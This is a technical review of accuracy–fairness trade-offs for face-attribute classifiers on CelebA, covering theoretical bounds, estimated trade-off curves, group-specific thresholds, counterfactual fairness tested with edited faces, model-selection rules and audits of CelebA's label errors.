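Most debiasing methods in the earlier experiments lost some accuracy on CelebA's natural test set, and a better method might have lost less. Whether any method could have avoided this loss entirely depends first on the fairness measure, because only some measures rule out a perfect classifier.

Suppose that 70% of women and 30% of men have an attribute, and that the test set has equally many of each. Under demographic parity, a classifier that labels 50% of the women positive must do the same for the men. It then misses at least 20 of every 100 women and wrongly labels at least 20 of every 100 men positive, so its average error is at least 20%. If it labels 70% of each group positive, it can get every woman right but must get at least 40 of every 100 men wrong, so its average error is again at least 20%. No other shared rate gives a lower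 average error. A perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of 40 points and no equalized odds gap.

### The floor under demographic parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general version. For any classifier that satisfies demographic parity,

error(a) + error(b) ≥ |P(Y = 1 | A = a) − P(Y = 1 | A = b)|

The bound follows from the two groups having the same positive rate, r. If 70% of a group has the attribute and the classifier labels a share r of it positive, at least |70% − r| of the group must have the wrong label. Whatever r is, the two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between the shares that have the attribute. This holds for every network and training method, and a classifier can sometimes meet the bound exactly. For example, if the target attribute is the sensitive attribute itself, a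 classifier that labels everyone positive mislabels all of one group and none of the other, so its error rates add up to 100%, the minimum the bound allows.

The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size. As Zhao and Gordon point out, overall error can therefore stay small if the group with the large error is a small minority. Blond hair in CelebA's test images is a mild case of this. Reaching exact parity with the fewest errors means labeling 20.2% of men blond, the same share as among women. This mislabels about 1,380 men who aren't blond, or 6.9% of the test set, so accuracy can't exceed 93.1%, whereas plain networks get nearly 96%.

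The 70/30 example is close to the real figures for attractiveness, a label that applies to 67.9% of the women and 27.9% of the men in the training images. Men make up 42% of the images, so a classifier with exact parity must fall at least 16.8 points short of perfect accuracy. The best such classifier would be about as accurate as an ordinary network without the constraint.

Requiring both demographic parity and equalized odds lowers accuracy further. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) prove in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* that when the share of positive labels differs between groups, a classifier that satisfies both is no more accurate than one that gives every image the same prediction. Under equalized odds, the two sexes receive positive predictions at different rates unless the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, in which case the prediction doesn't depend on the true label. For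 attractiveness, this limits accuracy to about 51%.

### When equalized odds costs accuracy

The label rates don't force a classifier to lose accuracy to satisfy equalized odds, but the images might. Suppose the best available network classifies 90% of women and 80% of men correctly, whatever their true label, and nobody can improve it on men. Equalizing the odds then requires making it less accurate on women. The lower accuracy on men could come from poor photographs, noisier labels or too few training examples.

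Chai and colleagues object that Dutta and colleagues' argument against a necessary trade-off relies on strong assumptions about the data and the classifier, which may not hold in practice. The best possible trade-off on real images therefore has to be estimated from such images.

### How U-FaTE draws its two curves

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) estimates the best possible trade-off on CelebA and distinguishes two limits. The label-space trade-off is the best accuracy at each level of fairness for a hypothetical classifier that knows the true label and sensitive attribute of every face. It depends only on the statistical relationship between the label and the attribute, so no algorithm can beat it. The data-space trade-off is the best that a classifier can do from the images. A classifier might reach the region between the two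 curves if it learned from additional data.

Their method for estimating both curves, U-FaTE, trains a network to make its features informative about the label and uninformative about the sensitive attribute. It maximises

(1 − λ) × D(features, Y) − λ × D(features, A given Y)

D measures statistical dependence by adding up squared covariances between the features and a large family of functions of the other variable, so it detects nonlinear as well as linear relationships. For equalized odds, the method measures dependence on the sensitive attribute among faces with the same true label, which is what "given Y" means. For demographic parity, it measures dependence over all faces. The fairness weight λ ranges from 0, where the method ignores fairness, to almost 1, where it considers little else.

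For each value of λ, training alternates between two steps on every batch of images:

1. Hold the main network (a ResNet-18) fixed and find the best final transformation of its features, called the fair encoder. This step has an exact solution. The problem reduces to finding eigenvectors, the directions in feature space that score highest on information about the label minus information about the sensitive attribute.
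2. Hold the encoder fixed and adjust the main network a little in the usual way.

Dehdashtian and colleagues then train a small classifier on the finished features and record its accuracy and fairness gap, which gives one point on the data-space curve. They repeat this with other values of λ to trace the rest of the curve. For the label-space curve, the network also receives the true label and the sensitive attribute as inputs.

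The exact step matters because the usual alternative, adversarial training, can give quite different results from run to run.

### The high-cheekbones experiment

The CelebA task was to predict high cheekbones, with sex and age combined into four sensitive groups (young women, young men, older women and older men). For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the label-space curve is almost flat at 100%, because a classifier that predicts every label correctly makes no errors in any group. The data-space curve is about 20 points lower where the fairness constraint is loose and about 40 points lower where it is strict, which implies that accuracy from images falls from about 80% to about 60% as the constraint tightens. These are rough readings from plots that also cover a set of census records. For demographic parity, the label-space curve itself drops, as Zhao and Gordon's bound requires.

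Dehdashtian and colleagues compared five existing methods for learning fair features against these curves. Three of them often came close to the best estimated accuracy but couldn't reach every level of fairness, however high the fairness weight. One of the three, K-TOpt, has an exact solution and came closest to the data-space curve, but it works only for demographic parity. An adversarial method covered the whole range of fairness levels but was the least stable of the five.

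Dehdashtian and colleagues also placed over 1,000 ready-made networks on the same plots. More than 100 were zero-shot models, which classify a face by comparing it with a written description and get no training on the task. All of the zero-shot models were far from the data-space curve. The researchers suggest this is because few captions on the internet mention high cheekbones, which seems likely.

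The other 900 or so were image networks whose features they fed into a simple classifier trained on the CelebA labels. More accurate networks tended to have smaller equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps. The most accurate reached the data-space curve, but at its unfair end, where both of these gaps were above 11 points and the demographic parity gap was above 20.

That pattern is consistent with a trade-off. A trade-off curve shows how much accuracy a developer loses by tightening the fairness constraint with the data and network held fixed. The 900 networks differ in quality, and better features reduce mistakes for every group, which leaves less room for error rates to differ between groups. A network that classifies 99% of every subgroup correctly can't have a gap in true positive rate above one percentage point. A developer with a mediocre network may therefore gain more fairness from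 a better network than from a penalty, and the penalty may still reduce accuracy once the better network is in place.

### How far to trust the curves

The estimated curves have errors in opposite directions. Dehdashtian and colleagues fitted them to the whole dataset without a held-out split, reasoning that this allows for any difference between training and test images and finds the best achievable result. Scoring a network on its own training images overstates its performance, as the perfect training scores of Sagawa and colleagues' networks showed. On FairFace, where the task was to predict sex fairly across seven ethnic groups, the data-space estimate under equalized odds had 97.9% accuracy and a gap of 1.1 points, compared with 93.4% and 2.1 points for the best rival. Part of that lead may come from the lack of a held-out split.

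However, the training procedure is not guaranteed to find the optimum, and Dehdashtian and colleagues state that both estimated curves are probably below the true ones. This seems true on CelebA, where an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 87.6% on high cheekbones in an experiment described below, well above the roughly 80% on the data-space curve where the fairness constraint is loosest. That network was pretrained on ImageNet, though, and extra data can take a classifier past the data-space curve even if the curve is estimated correctly. On FairFace, several networks with large pretraining sets did pass it. Still, nearly everyone starts from a pretrained network, so a limit that excludes pretraining has little practical use.

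The curve is also suspiciously steep. Park and colleagues made a classifier fairer for sex and age jointly while losing 2.3 points on attractiveness, whereas U-FaTE's curve drops by around 20 points on cheekbones. The tasks differ, and the strict end of the curve requires more fairness than Park and colleagues achieved. But much of the drop could come from how the network trains when λ is high, rather than from how much information the photographs hold.

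### Moving the threshold separately for each group

Theory offers another route to the limit, which starts from probabilities. If a developer knew the exact probability that each face has the attribute, the most accurate classifier would label a face positive whenever that probability exceeds 50%. A fair Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate one that also keeps a fairness gap below a chosen size. For demographic parity, equal opportunity and several other measures, it applies the same rule with a different threshold for each group. *FairRR* (2024) sets out the formulas. For demographic parity, with a as the group that gets more positive labels and p_a and p_b as the groups' shares of the population, they come to

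threshold for a = ½ + t / (2p_a)

threshold for b = ½ − t / (2p_b)

At a given t, narrowing the gap by one more point lowers accuracy by t points. With CelebA's training mix of 58% women and 42% men, t = 0.1 gives a threshold of 58.6% for women and 38.1% for men. At t = 0.3 the thresholds are 75.9% and 14.3%, so the classifier predicts against even quite clear probabilities, such as 75% for a woman or 15% for a man. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) prove in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* that as the gap shrinks, each further cut of the same size lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. In one of their simulations, cutting the equal opportunity gap from 30 points to 20 lowered the best possible classifier's accuracy by 0.4 points, cutting it to 10 lowered accuracy by another 0.8, and cutting it to zero by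 another 1.4.

For equal opportunity, the thresholds depend on how common each group's positive faces are. Write q_a and q_b for the shares of all images that show, say, a blond woman and a blond man:

threshold for a = q_a / (2q_a − t)

threshold for b = q_b / (2q_b + t)

Equal opportunity on blond hair sacrifices little accuracy because blond men are only 0.85% of CelebA's training images. Even a small t greatly lowers the threshold for classifying men as blond, which falls to 10% at t = 0.068. At that threshold, closing one more point of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.068 points, and each earlier point lowered it by less. If this threshold were enough to close a gap of 50 points, the total loss would therefore be less than 3.4 points of accuracy. Group DRO lost two points in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, which is in the same range.

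All this assumes correct probabilities, which a trained network only approximates. These versions of the rule also require each new person's sex, but the theory covers classifiers without that information too.

Two years earlier, the same three researchers had tried thresholds of this kind on CelebA in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity* (Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng, 2022). They used a different fairness measure, predictive parity, which requires positive labels to be correct equally often for women and men. They trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, then set one threshold per sex on the validation split. They averaged ten runs for each of 26 attributes, leaving out twelve that were too skewed by sex. They also left out "young", because thresholds can fail to achieve parity when an attribute is very common in one group. Labelling everyone in that group positive is already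 right most of the time, and a higher threshold can only raise the share of positive labels that are correct.

| Attribute | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, fair | Predictive parity gap, plain | Gap, fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones | 87.6% | 87.5% | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| Attractive | 82.6% | 82.5% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| Blond hair | 95.9% | 95.8% | 11.9 | 2.8 |
| Wearing earrings | 90.8% | 88.9% | 20.7 | 7.5 |
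| Narrow eyes | 87.5% | 87.3% | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| Straight hair | 84.2% | 84.2% | 2.0 | 5.6 |

Over all 26 attributes, the average gap fell from 8.3 to 4.1 points and accuracy fell by less than 0.2 points. The gap widened for five attributes. Most of those already had small gaps, so errors in thresholds chosen on the validation images probably outweighed the benefit.

These numbers are the best evidence so far that some kind of fairness is possible on CelebA with almost no loss of accuracy, but they don't apply to equalized odds. Ordinary training already tends towards predictive parity, because when a network's probabilities are accurate, predictions of "80% likely" are correct about 80% of the time for both sexes. When the groups' true rates differ, an imperfect yes/no classifier can't satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds, a theorem that Zhao and Gordon credit to Chouldechova.

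### A frontier that is almost flat

Chai and colleagues estimate the best possible trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds, with attractiveness as the target and sex as the sensitive attribute. They optimise the true positive rate and true negative rate of each sex directly, without a network. For each permitted gap between the sexes, they find the four rates that give the highest overall accuracy. Overall accuracy may not exceed that of plain training, and accuracy for each sex may not exceed what plain training on either all the images or only that sex's images achieves for that sex.

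The resulting frontier hardly drops as the permitted equalized odds gap shrinks to zero, while the frontier for demographic parity drops noticeably. Chai and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and equalized odds is not inherent.

The flat line is weaker evidence than it looks, because the arithmetic almost guarantees it. Suppose plain training is right about 80% of women and 86% of men. A true positive rate of 75.2% and a true negative rate of 90.2% for both sexes would give exactly those accuracies, because a larger share of women are labelled positive. The gap would then be zero with no loss of accuracy. The calculation doesn't check whether any network can achieve those rates on those photographs. The frontier is an upper bound, as Chai and colleagues describe it, and is more like the label-space curve than the data-space one.

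Their results with actual classifiers are more useful. All of them start from a ResNet-50, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 82.7% | 26.4 |
| Random flipping of some answers | 80.9% | 12.3 |
| Separate threshold for each sex | 80.8% | 5.5 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 81.2% | 4.8 |
| Selective last-layer retraining | 81.7% | 4.1 |
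| Chai and colleagues' method | 81.5% | 3.0 |

Chai and colleagues' own method retrains a very small last layer with a separate offset for women and men, so it too requires knowing each person's sex. It removed nearly nine tenths of the gap and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. The last four rows differ in accuracy by less than the standard deviations, which run up to 1.3 points. Chai and colleagues also derived a formula for the accuracy lost by closing the gap completely, assuming that the network's scores follow bell curves of equal width in every subgroup. The formula gives a loss of 2.9 points on CelebA. Equalized odds on this task therefore lowers accuracy by somewhere between zero, as on their frontier, and about three points, a much smaller range than U-FaTE's curve would suggest for cheekbones.

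Their demographic parity figures are harder to believe. The reported gap falls from 18.6 points with plain training to 2.9 with the method, while accuracy falls from 82.7% to 81.2%. By the same reasoning as in Zhao and Gordon's proof, a gap of 2.9 points requires the error rates of the two sexes to add up to at least 37 points, because the shares of women and men labelled attractive differ by 40 points. An overall error of 18.8% gives a total of about 38 if the sexes have similar error rates. Nearly every mistake would therefore have to be a woman labelled attractive but classified as unattractive, or a man labelled unattractive but classified as attractive. A network that gets 17% of faces wrong before any debiasing can't plausibly do that. Two rival methods in the same table have similar figures, so the cause may lie in how the paper computes the gap.

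### Confidence intervals for the curve

Every curve so far is a single line, drawn from a limited number of images. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) examined how uncertain such curves are. In one example, they evaluated the same network on two different samples of COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal records, and got two visibly different curves. A reader who thought the curves came from two methods would have judged one method worse.

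Tracing a trade-off curve usually means training dozens of networks, each with a different fairness weight λ. Taufiq and colleagues instead train one network that takes λ as an extra input alongside the image, with a new random value for each batch. After training, they can set λ to any value and measure the resulting accuracy and fairness gap. In their comparison, this network took 105 minutes to train, while 40 separate networks took about 100 minutes each.

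They then score the network on held-out calibration images and build an interval around the best achievable gap at each level of accuracy. The upper end is fairly easy to set. If a network is at least 90% accurate with a gap of at most 8 points, allowing for sampling error in both figures, the best achievable gap at 90% accuracy can't be above 8 points. This holds even for a badly trained network, though the interval will be wide. The lower end is harder to set, since failing to find a fairer network doesn't prove that none exists. Taufiq and colleagues train two additional networks in the ordinary way and lower the bound if either beats the main one. They proved that the main network's shortfall from the best achievable trade-off shrinks as training data grows, but its size for a particular dataset remains a guess.

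Sampling error alone can be large. The simplest formula they use, Hoeffding's inequality, puts a 95% interval of

± √( ln(40) / 2n )

around an accuracy measured on n images. For a tenth of CelebA, about 20,000 images, that is just under one point either way. Applied to the accuracy on 180 blond men, it is ten points either way, about twice as wide as the standard error suggests at 85% accuracy, because the formula makes few assumptions.

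On CelebA, the curve for demographic parity is nearly flat at lower accuracies and rises sharply above 90%, so giving up the last few points of accuracy removes much of the gap. On COMPAS and a census income dataset, the gap grows gradually. Networks reach only about 83% accuracy when predicting attractiveness, so the CelebA curve must describe an easier attribute, and the curves for other targets may differ in shape.

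Taufiq and colleagues used the intervals to judge other methods, pooling results across four datasets and three fairness measures. For adversarial training, 45% of the results fell in the region where a better trade-off very probably exists. This share dropped to 20% when they also allowed for sampling error in the methods' own scores.

| Method | Clearly suboptimal | Clearly suboptimal, allowing for error in its own scores |
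|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% |
| Post-processing | 35% | 23% |
| Penalty with a log-sigmoid term | 33% | 25% |
| Reductions (repeated reweighting) | 21% | 18% |
| Linear penalty | 14% | 11% |
| Penalty with smoothed density estimates | 3% | 0% |

So more than half of the apparent failures of adversarial training could be noise. A quarter of the results for one of the penalties still look worse than they need to be, which is a large share for methods published as improvements.

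Computing the intervals requires the sensitive attribute of each calibration image, which a real project may have for only a few images. Taufiq and colleagues tested intervals on CelebA that used a second classifier's predictions of the attribute instead. When those predictions were less than 90% accurate, the intervals often did not contain the measured trade-offs. To correct the intervals, they used 50 images with true attribute labels to estimate how much the predictions distort the fairness gap, together with 2,500 images that had only predicted labels. The corrected intervals were wider and contained the measured trade-offs.

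## Edited faces as a test of counterfactual fairness

The trade-off curves compare error rates between groups. Researchers also study fairness one person at a time, by asking whether a classifier would give a woman's photo the same answer if she were a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a prediction as counterfactually fair if it stays the same when a person's sensitive attribute changes, together with whatever that attribute causes, and everything else stays as it was.

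A classifier that labels every face "not blond" satisfies this definition, just as it satisfies equalized odds. Anyone who applies the definition must also decide which counterfactual worlds to compare, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out. For a photo of a woman, for example, they must decide whether she would still have long hair and makeup if she were a man.

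Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that counterfactual fairness can be equivalent to demographic parity, equalized odds or calibration (scores that mean the same thing in every group), depending on how the data came about. They also argue that, under plausible conditions, the counterfactually fair classifier is the most accurate one on unbiased data.

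If that carried over to photographs, a developer could reach equalized odds by training a network to give the same prediction when a face's sex is changed. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on CelebA in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* and found that it doesn't carry over. The study first appeared at NeurIPS in 2024, so its image editor is older than the 2026 date suggests.

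### CelebA-CF

Photos of the same person as a man and as a woman aren't available, so Jung, Yu and colleagues made them with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions. They told it to "turn the woman into a man" or the reverse. They edited 720 faces from CelebA's test split, 180 for each combination of hair colour and sex, including every blond man in the split.

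Five annotators then judged each pair. Their guidelines listed nine features that differ between the sexes, including facial hair, jawline, brow ridge, hairline and makeup, which was listed because the editor tended to remove it when making a face more masculine. Only the 230 pairs that at least three annotators accepted were kept. The filter removed 57% of the edits that started from a woman and 80% of those that started from a man, leaving about 155 woman-to-man pairs and 75 man-to-woman pairs.

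Five other annotators checked the remaining pairs. By majority vote, they judged that the edit had changed the person's sex correctly in 96.5% of pairs and had preserved blond hair, grey hair and smiling in 96.0% of cases on average. They did not check hair length, which matters a great deal.

### Consistent answers, unequal errors

Jung, Yu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to predict blond hair, using CelebA's official split. On the ordinary test images, they measured accuracy and the equalized odds gap (the larger of the between-group differences in true and false positive rates). On the 230 pairs, they measured the share of predictions that changed after editing. All figures are averages over four training runs.

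They tried two simple ways of using edited training images. One adds the edited copies to the training set. The other, counterfactual pairing, penalizes the squared distance between the network's outputs for a photo and its edited version.

| | Accuracy | Changed predictions | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 |
| Edited copies added | 95.41% | 4.65% | 44.71 |
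| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 |

Pairing cut changed predictions by three quarters, but it led to about 285 more mistakes on the test set and did not narrow the gap between men and women. The gap rose by four points, less than the baseline's standard deviation of 5.6, so it is safer to say that pairing didn't help than that it widened the gap. The team chose the strength of the pairing penalty based only on changed predictions, and another strength might have given a smaller gap.

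A classifier can give the same answer for a person's original and edited photos and still be wrong. The pairing-trained network classified 75.2% of the edited faces correctly, slightly fewer than the 77.2% for plain training. Since it almost never changed its answer, its accuracy on the original photos of the same people must have been about as low.

### Hair length

Women in CelebA tend to have longer hair than men. Jung, Yu and colleagues treat sex as a set of visible physical traits, such as jaw shape, and hair length as correlated with those traits but not caused by them. A correct edit therefore changes the jaw and leaves the hair alone, and a network that has learned to ignore jaw shape can still use hair length as a clue to sex.

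Suppose a classifier recognises as blond 95% of people with long blond hair and 40% of people with short blond hair, whatever their sex. Editing a photo to turn a woman into a man without changing her hair never changes the classifier's answer, so the classifier is counterfactually fair. But if 90% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, it recognises 89.5% of the blond women and 45.5% of the blond men, an equalized odds gap of 44 points.

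The study's theorem puts a ceiling on this effect. Write c for how the hair colour looks in the image and g for the hair length. For a counterfactually fair classifier and a given true label,

gap between the sexes ≤ average over c of [ largest difference between P(Ŷ = 1 | c, g) and P(Ŷ = 1 | c, g′) for any two lengths g and g′ ]

The gap can't exceed the largest effect that hair length has on the classifier's answer, averaged over hair colours. In the example, this limit is 55 points. If hair length has no effect, the gap is zero, but a large effect doesn't guarantee a large gap. The proof assumes that, for a given true label, hair colour looks the same on men and women and at every length. That is doubtful for photographs, because short hair shows less colour and the labellers may have used "blond" a little differently for men.

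To test the explanation, the team took 160 faces, 40 per subgroup, and painted rough strokes over each one, using the hair colour to lengthen the hair or the background colour to shorten it. A second diffusion model turned the results into realistic pictures. The plainly trained network changed its prediction on 15.3% of these faces and the pairing-trained network on 20.4%. The team interprets this to mean that a network deprived of one shortcut relies more on the others. The difference is about eight faces, but a controlled experiment on object pictures supports the finding. It used one kind of image noise as the sensitive attribute and another to stand in for hair length. As the team increased the correlation between the two, pairing kept predictions consistent, but its equalized odds gap grew.

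Hair length was an intuitive choice, but it may not be the main cause. A simple classifier using the pairing-trained network's features predicted hats (72.6% accuracy) and fringes (68.1%) more accurately than hair length (64.9%).

### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

The remedy in the study, like Fair Feature Distillation, trains a student network to imitate a teacher. The teacher is a plain network, because it depends less on hair length than a pairing-trained one. For each training photo, the method averages the teacher's features for the photo and for its edited version:

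target = ½ × [ teacher(photo) + teacher(edited photo) ]

The student learns to reproduce this target for both versions. The full loss, averaged over the training images, is

classification loss + (μ/2) × [ ‖student(photo) − target‖² + ‖student(edited photo) − target‖² ] + λ × ‖student(photo) − student(edited photo)‖²

The averaging removes much of what the edit changed, and copying the teacher helps keep the student from relying more heavily on hair length. The λ term is the pairing penalty described earlier.

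| | Accuracy | Changed predictions | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 |
| Reweighting by subgroup | 95.16% | 5.50% | 24.21 |
| Fair Feature Distillation | 94.37% | 4.61% | 19.00 |
| Fair Feature Distillation, edited copies added | 93.78% | 3.87% | 14.36 |
| Counterfactual distillation, no pairing term | 94.12% | 4.31% | 14.11 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 |

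The method cut the gap by nearly three quarters, and its predictions changed on only 10.9% of the faces with edited hair. With a pairing-trained teacher instead of a plain one, the gap was 34.5 points, which fits the explanation. The method also classified 90.1% of the edited faces correctly, 13 points more than plain training.

Accuracy fell by 2.5 points, or about 490 more mistakes on the natural test set. The pairing term doesn't seem worth including, since dropping it raised accuracy by a full point and changed neither fairness figure by more than the noise. Fair Feature Distillation with edited copies did about as well.

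Reweighting, which needs no edited images, roughly halved both problems and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Jung, Yu and colleagues' conclusion that methods aimed at group fairness barely affect counterfactual fairness is wrong for CelebA. It holds only for their second dataset, LFW, where the task was to predict smiling. Their comparison omits group DRO, which in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, with a larger network, did about as well as counterfactual distillation.

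### Choosing models under an accuracy floor

The team chose each method's strength setting by keeping only models with at least 98% of the accuracy of plain training, then picking the fairest of these on the validation split. "Fairest" meant the fewest changed predictions for methods aimed at counterfactual fairness, and the smallest equalized odds gap for methods aimed at group fairness.

The accuracy floor largely decides how much accuracy a method appears to lose. If a method gets steadily fairer as its penalty grows, the rule selects a penalty that brings accuracy down close to the floor. A reported loss of nearly two points then mostly reflects the loss the rule allows, which is 1.9 points, or about 380 test faces, when the floor is 98% of 95.53%. With a stricter floor, the same method would appear to lose less accuracy and be less fair.

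Counterfactual distillation still had a test accuracy of 93.08%, below the floor of 93.62% (98% of the baseline's accuracy). This doesn't prove that the team broke its own rule, because a model can meet the floor on validation images and miss it on test images. But the study also lists test results for five values of μ.

| μ | Accuracy | Changed predictions | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
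| 0.01 | 94.13% | 4.40% | 14.83 |
| 0.1 | 94.13% | 3.03% | 14.45 |
| 1 | 93.63% | 4.24% | 13.84 |
| 7 | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 |
| 10 | 92.93% | 4.10% | 13.67 |

The rule would give μ = 0.1 on these test scores, which has the fewest changed predictions and a point more accuracy. The main results use μ = 7, which has the smallest equalized odds gap but the most changed predictions of the five settings. The settings may have ranked differently on the validation images. Either way, the method's trade-off is better than the main results suggest, because a thousandfold change in μ moves the equalized odds gap by less than two points.

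Two earlier papers by overlapping teams set the accuracy floor at 95%. Jung, Chun and Moon (2021), in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, used that floor for CelebA and UTKFace, and 90% for criminal records. If no setting reached the floor, they reported the most accurate one. They say readers should compare the methods mainly on fairness, since the selection rule already accounts for accuracy.

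On a natural test set, a blond-hair classifier with this baseline could make about 950 extra mistakes under a 95% floor, compared with 380 under a 98% floor. The choice of floor would change which methods qualify for the table. Judged by test scores against their own baselines, deep feature reweighting (91.3% against 95.3%) and Group DRO (92.9% against 94.9%) meet a 95% floor but miss a 98% floor, Group DRO by a tenth of a point.

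In *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2023) applied the 95% floor to accuracy with every subgroup weighted equally. Their method, FairDRO, applies a variant of Group DRO separately to blond and non-blond faces. The gap here is the averaged version.

| CelebA, blond hair | Balanced accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training with balanced loss | 85.80% | 14.24 |
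| Constrained optimisation | 83.23% | 1.46 |
| FairDRO | 87.95% | 2.57 |
| Fair Feature Distillation | 90.97% | 4.44 |

The accuracy floor of 81.5% hardly mattered, because most of the debiasing methods were more accurate than plain training on this measure. The rule ranks constrained optimisation first, although that method is almost eight points less accurate than Fair Feature Distillation and only three points fairer. The floor mattered more on UTKFace, where one reweighting method lost 3.3 points of accuracy to narrow the gap from 19.4 to 16.9 points. A 98% floor would have ruled that method out.

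An accuracy floor stops a useless but perfectly equal classifier from ranking first, and it is better than letting each team choose which point to report. But it reduces each method to one point. Jung, Park and colleagues also plot accuracy against the gap for every setting they tried, so readers can choose their own floor.

### Limits of the edited pairs

With 230 pairs, each pair accounts for 0.43 points of the share of changed predictions, and a true rate of 4% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The fall from 10.26% to 2.53% is too large to be chance, but the better methods differ by only a few pairs. The pairs also aren't a random sample. The filter kept one in five of the men, so the test mostly measures whether predictions change when a woman's face is edited to look like a man's, for faces that the editor handles well.

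Some changed predictions may be correct. If an edit makes blond hair look brown, a perfect classifier changes its prediction and scores worse. The second group of annotators found that about 4% of the checked attributes had changed, which is as large as the rates of changed predictions that distinguish the better methods.

Jung, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the binary sex label can't represent the full range of sex characteristics. They also warn that InstructPix2Pix may have biases that the filter didn't remove. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, tested six newer editors on CelebA and another set of celebrity photos and counted about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. Several editors changed the hair colour when asked only for a new hairstyle, and all six made more unrequested changes to men than to women.

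Editing can also change skin colour. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three image editors with instructions such as showing the person as a doctor or a cleaner. Two AI models judged that 62–71% of the edited portraits had lighter skin. The share was 72–75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for White people. Human raters saw less lightening on average but confirmed that it differed by race. Neither study tested InstructPix2Pix or edits that change a person's sex, but an edit that lightens skin while changing sex would not isolate the effect of sex.

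The training images are more exposed to these errors than the test pairs because the team did not filter them. In its experiment with noisy object pictures, the team deliberately spoiled 20% to 60% of the counterfactual training images. The share of predictions that changed stayed near 3%, but the equalized odds gap rose from 7.3 points to between 11.4 and 14.9. With plain training, the gap was 27.5 points.

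## Errors in the labels of CelebA and UTKFace

Every accuracy score and fairness gap so far measures a classifier's predictions against the labels supplied with the photographs. If a label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as an error. Liu and colleagues gave no estimate of label accuracy when they released CelebA.

### Two audits of CelebA

For *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), Wu, Bezold and colleagues had two people independently mark all forty attributes on 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA faces. The two agreed on at least 95% of the faces for only 12 attributes, including eyeglasses, hats and sex. On high cheekbones, pointy nose and oval face, they agreed about half the time, as often as two coin tosses would match.

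They then found 5,068 pairs of duplicate photos in CelebA, where the copies may differ in brightness or other edits. Both copies should have the same labels, but every attribute had contradictory labels on some pairs, from 10 pairs for eyeglasses to 860 for pointy nose. These pairs in effect give one image two labels, whereas Zietlow and colleagues set label noise to zero in their bias–variance argument because CelebA records one label per image.

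Wu and colleagues also estimated how often the supplied labels are wrong for the 12 consistent attributes. For each attribute, two people checked at least 500 faces labeled "yes" and at least 500 labeled "no", and settled disagreements by discussion. Some of the results follow.

| Attribute | "Yes" labels that are wrong | "No" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |
| Wearing necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% |
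| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |

The paper's abstract gives the two rates for "mouth slightly open" the other way round, but its corrected labels confirm the order shown here.

Some of these errors are differences of definition. The auditors looked at cropped faces, so they counted a necklace label as an error if the crop had removed a necklace that the original labellers saw in the full photo. *MAAD-Face* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller audit, in which three evaluators checked 50 "yes" and 50 "no" labels per attribute. The evaluators agreed with 85% of CelebA's labels overall. They rejected only 6% of the goatee labels, against 57% in the other audit, and accepted 88% of the labels for high cheekbones, on which Wu and colleagues' annotators could not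 agree with each other. Terhörst and colleagues advise treating their figures as indicators only, which seems wise for both audits.

### The attributes used in debiasing experiments

Wu and colleagues have no error rates for the usual debiasing targets because none of them is among the 12 consistent attributes. The two audits include other evidence on these targets and on the usual sensitive attributes, young and male.

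| Attribute | Faces on which two annotators disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicate pairs with contradictory labels (of 5,068) | Labels that Terhörst and colleagues' evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 81% |
| Wavy hair | 299 | 441 | 82% |
| Big nose | 286 | 343 | 79% |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 75% |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 94% |
| Blond hair | 101 | 112 | 94% |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 100% |

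Attractiveness, wavy hair and big nose are poor targets by all three measures, while smiling and blond hair are much better. "Young" is a weak sensitive attribute. The evaluators saw 50 faces labelled young and considered only 26 of them to be young.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*. They trained a classifier on CelebA and found that many faces score close to the cut-off between yes and no for attractiveness, big nose, wavy hair, smiling and young, so a slightly stricter or looser judge would change many of these labels. But few faces score near the cut-off for blond hair and sex.

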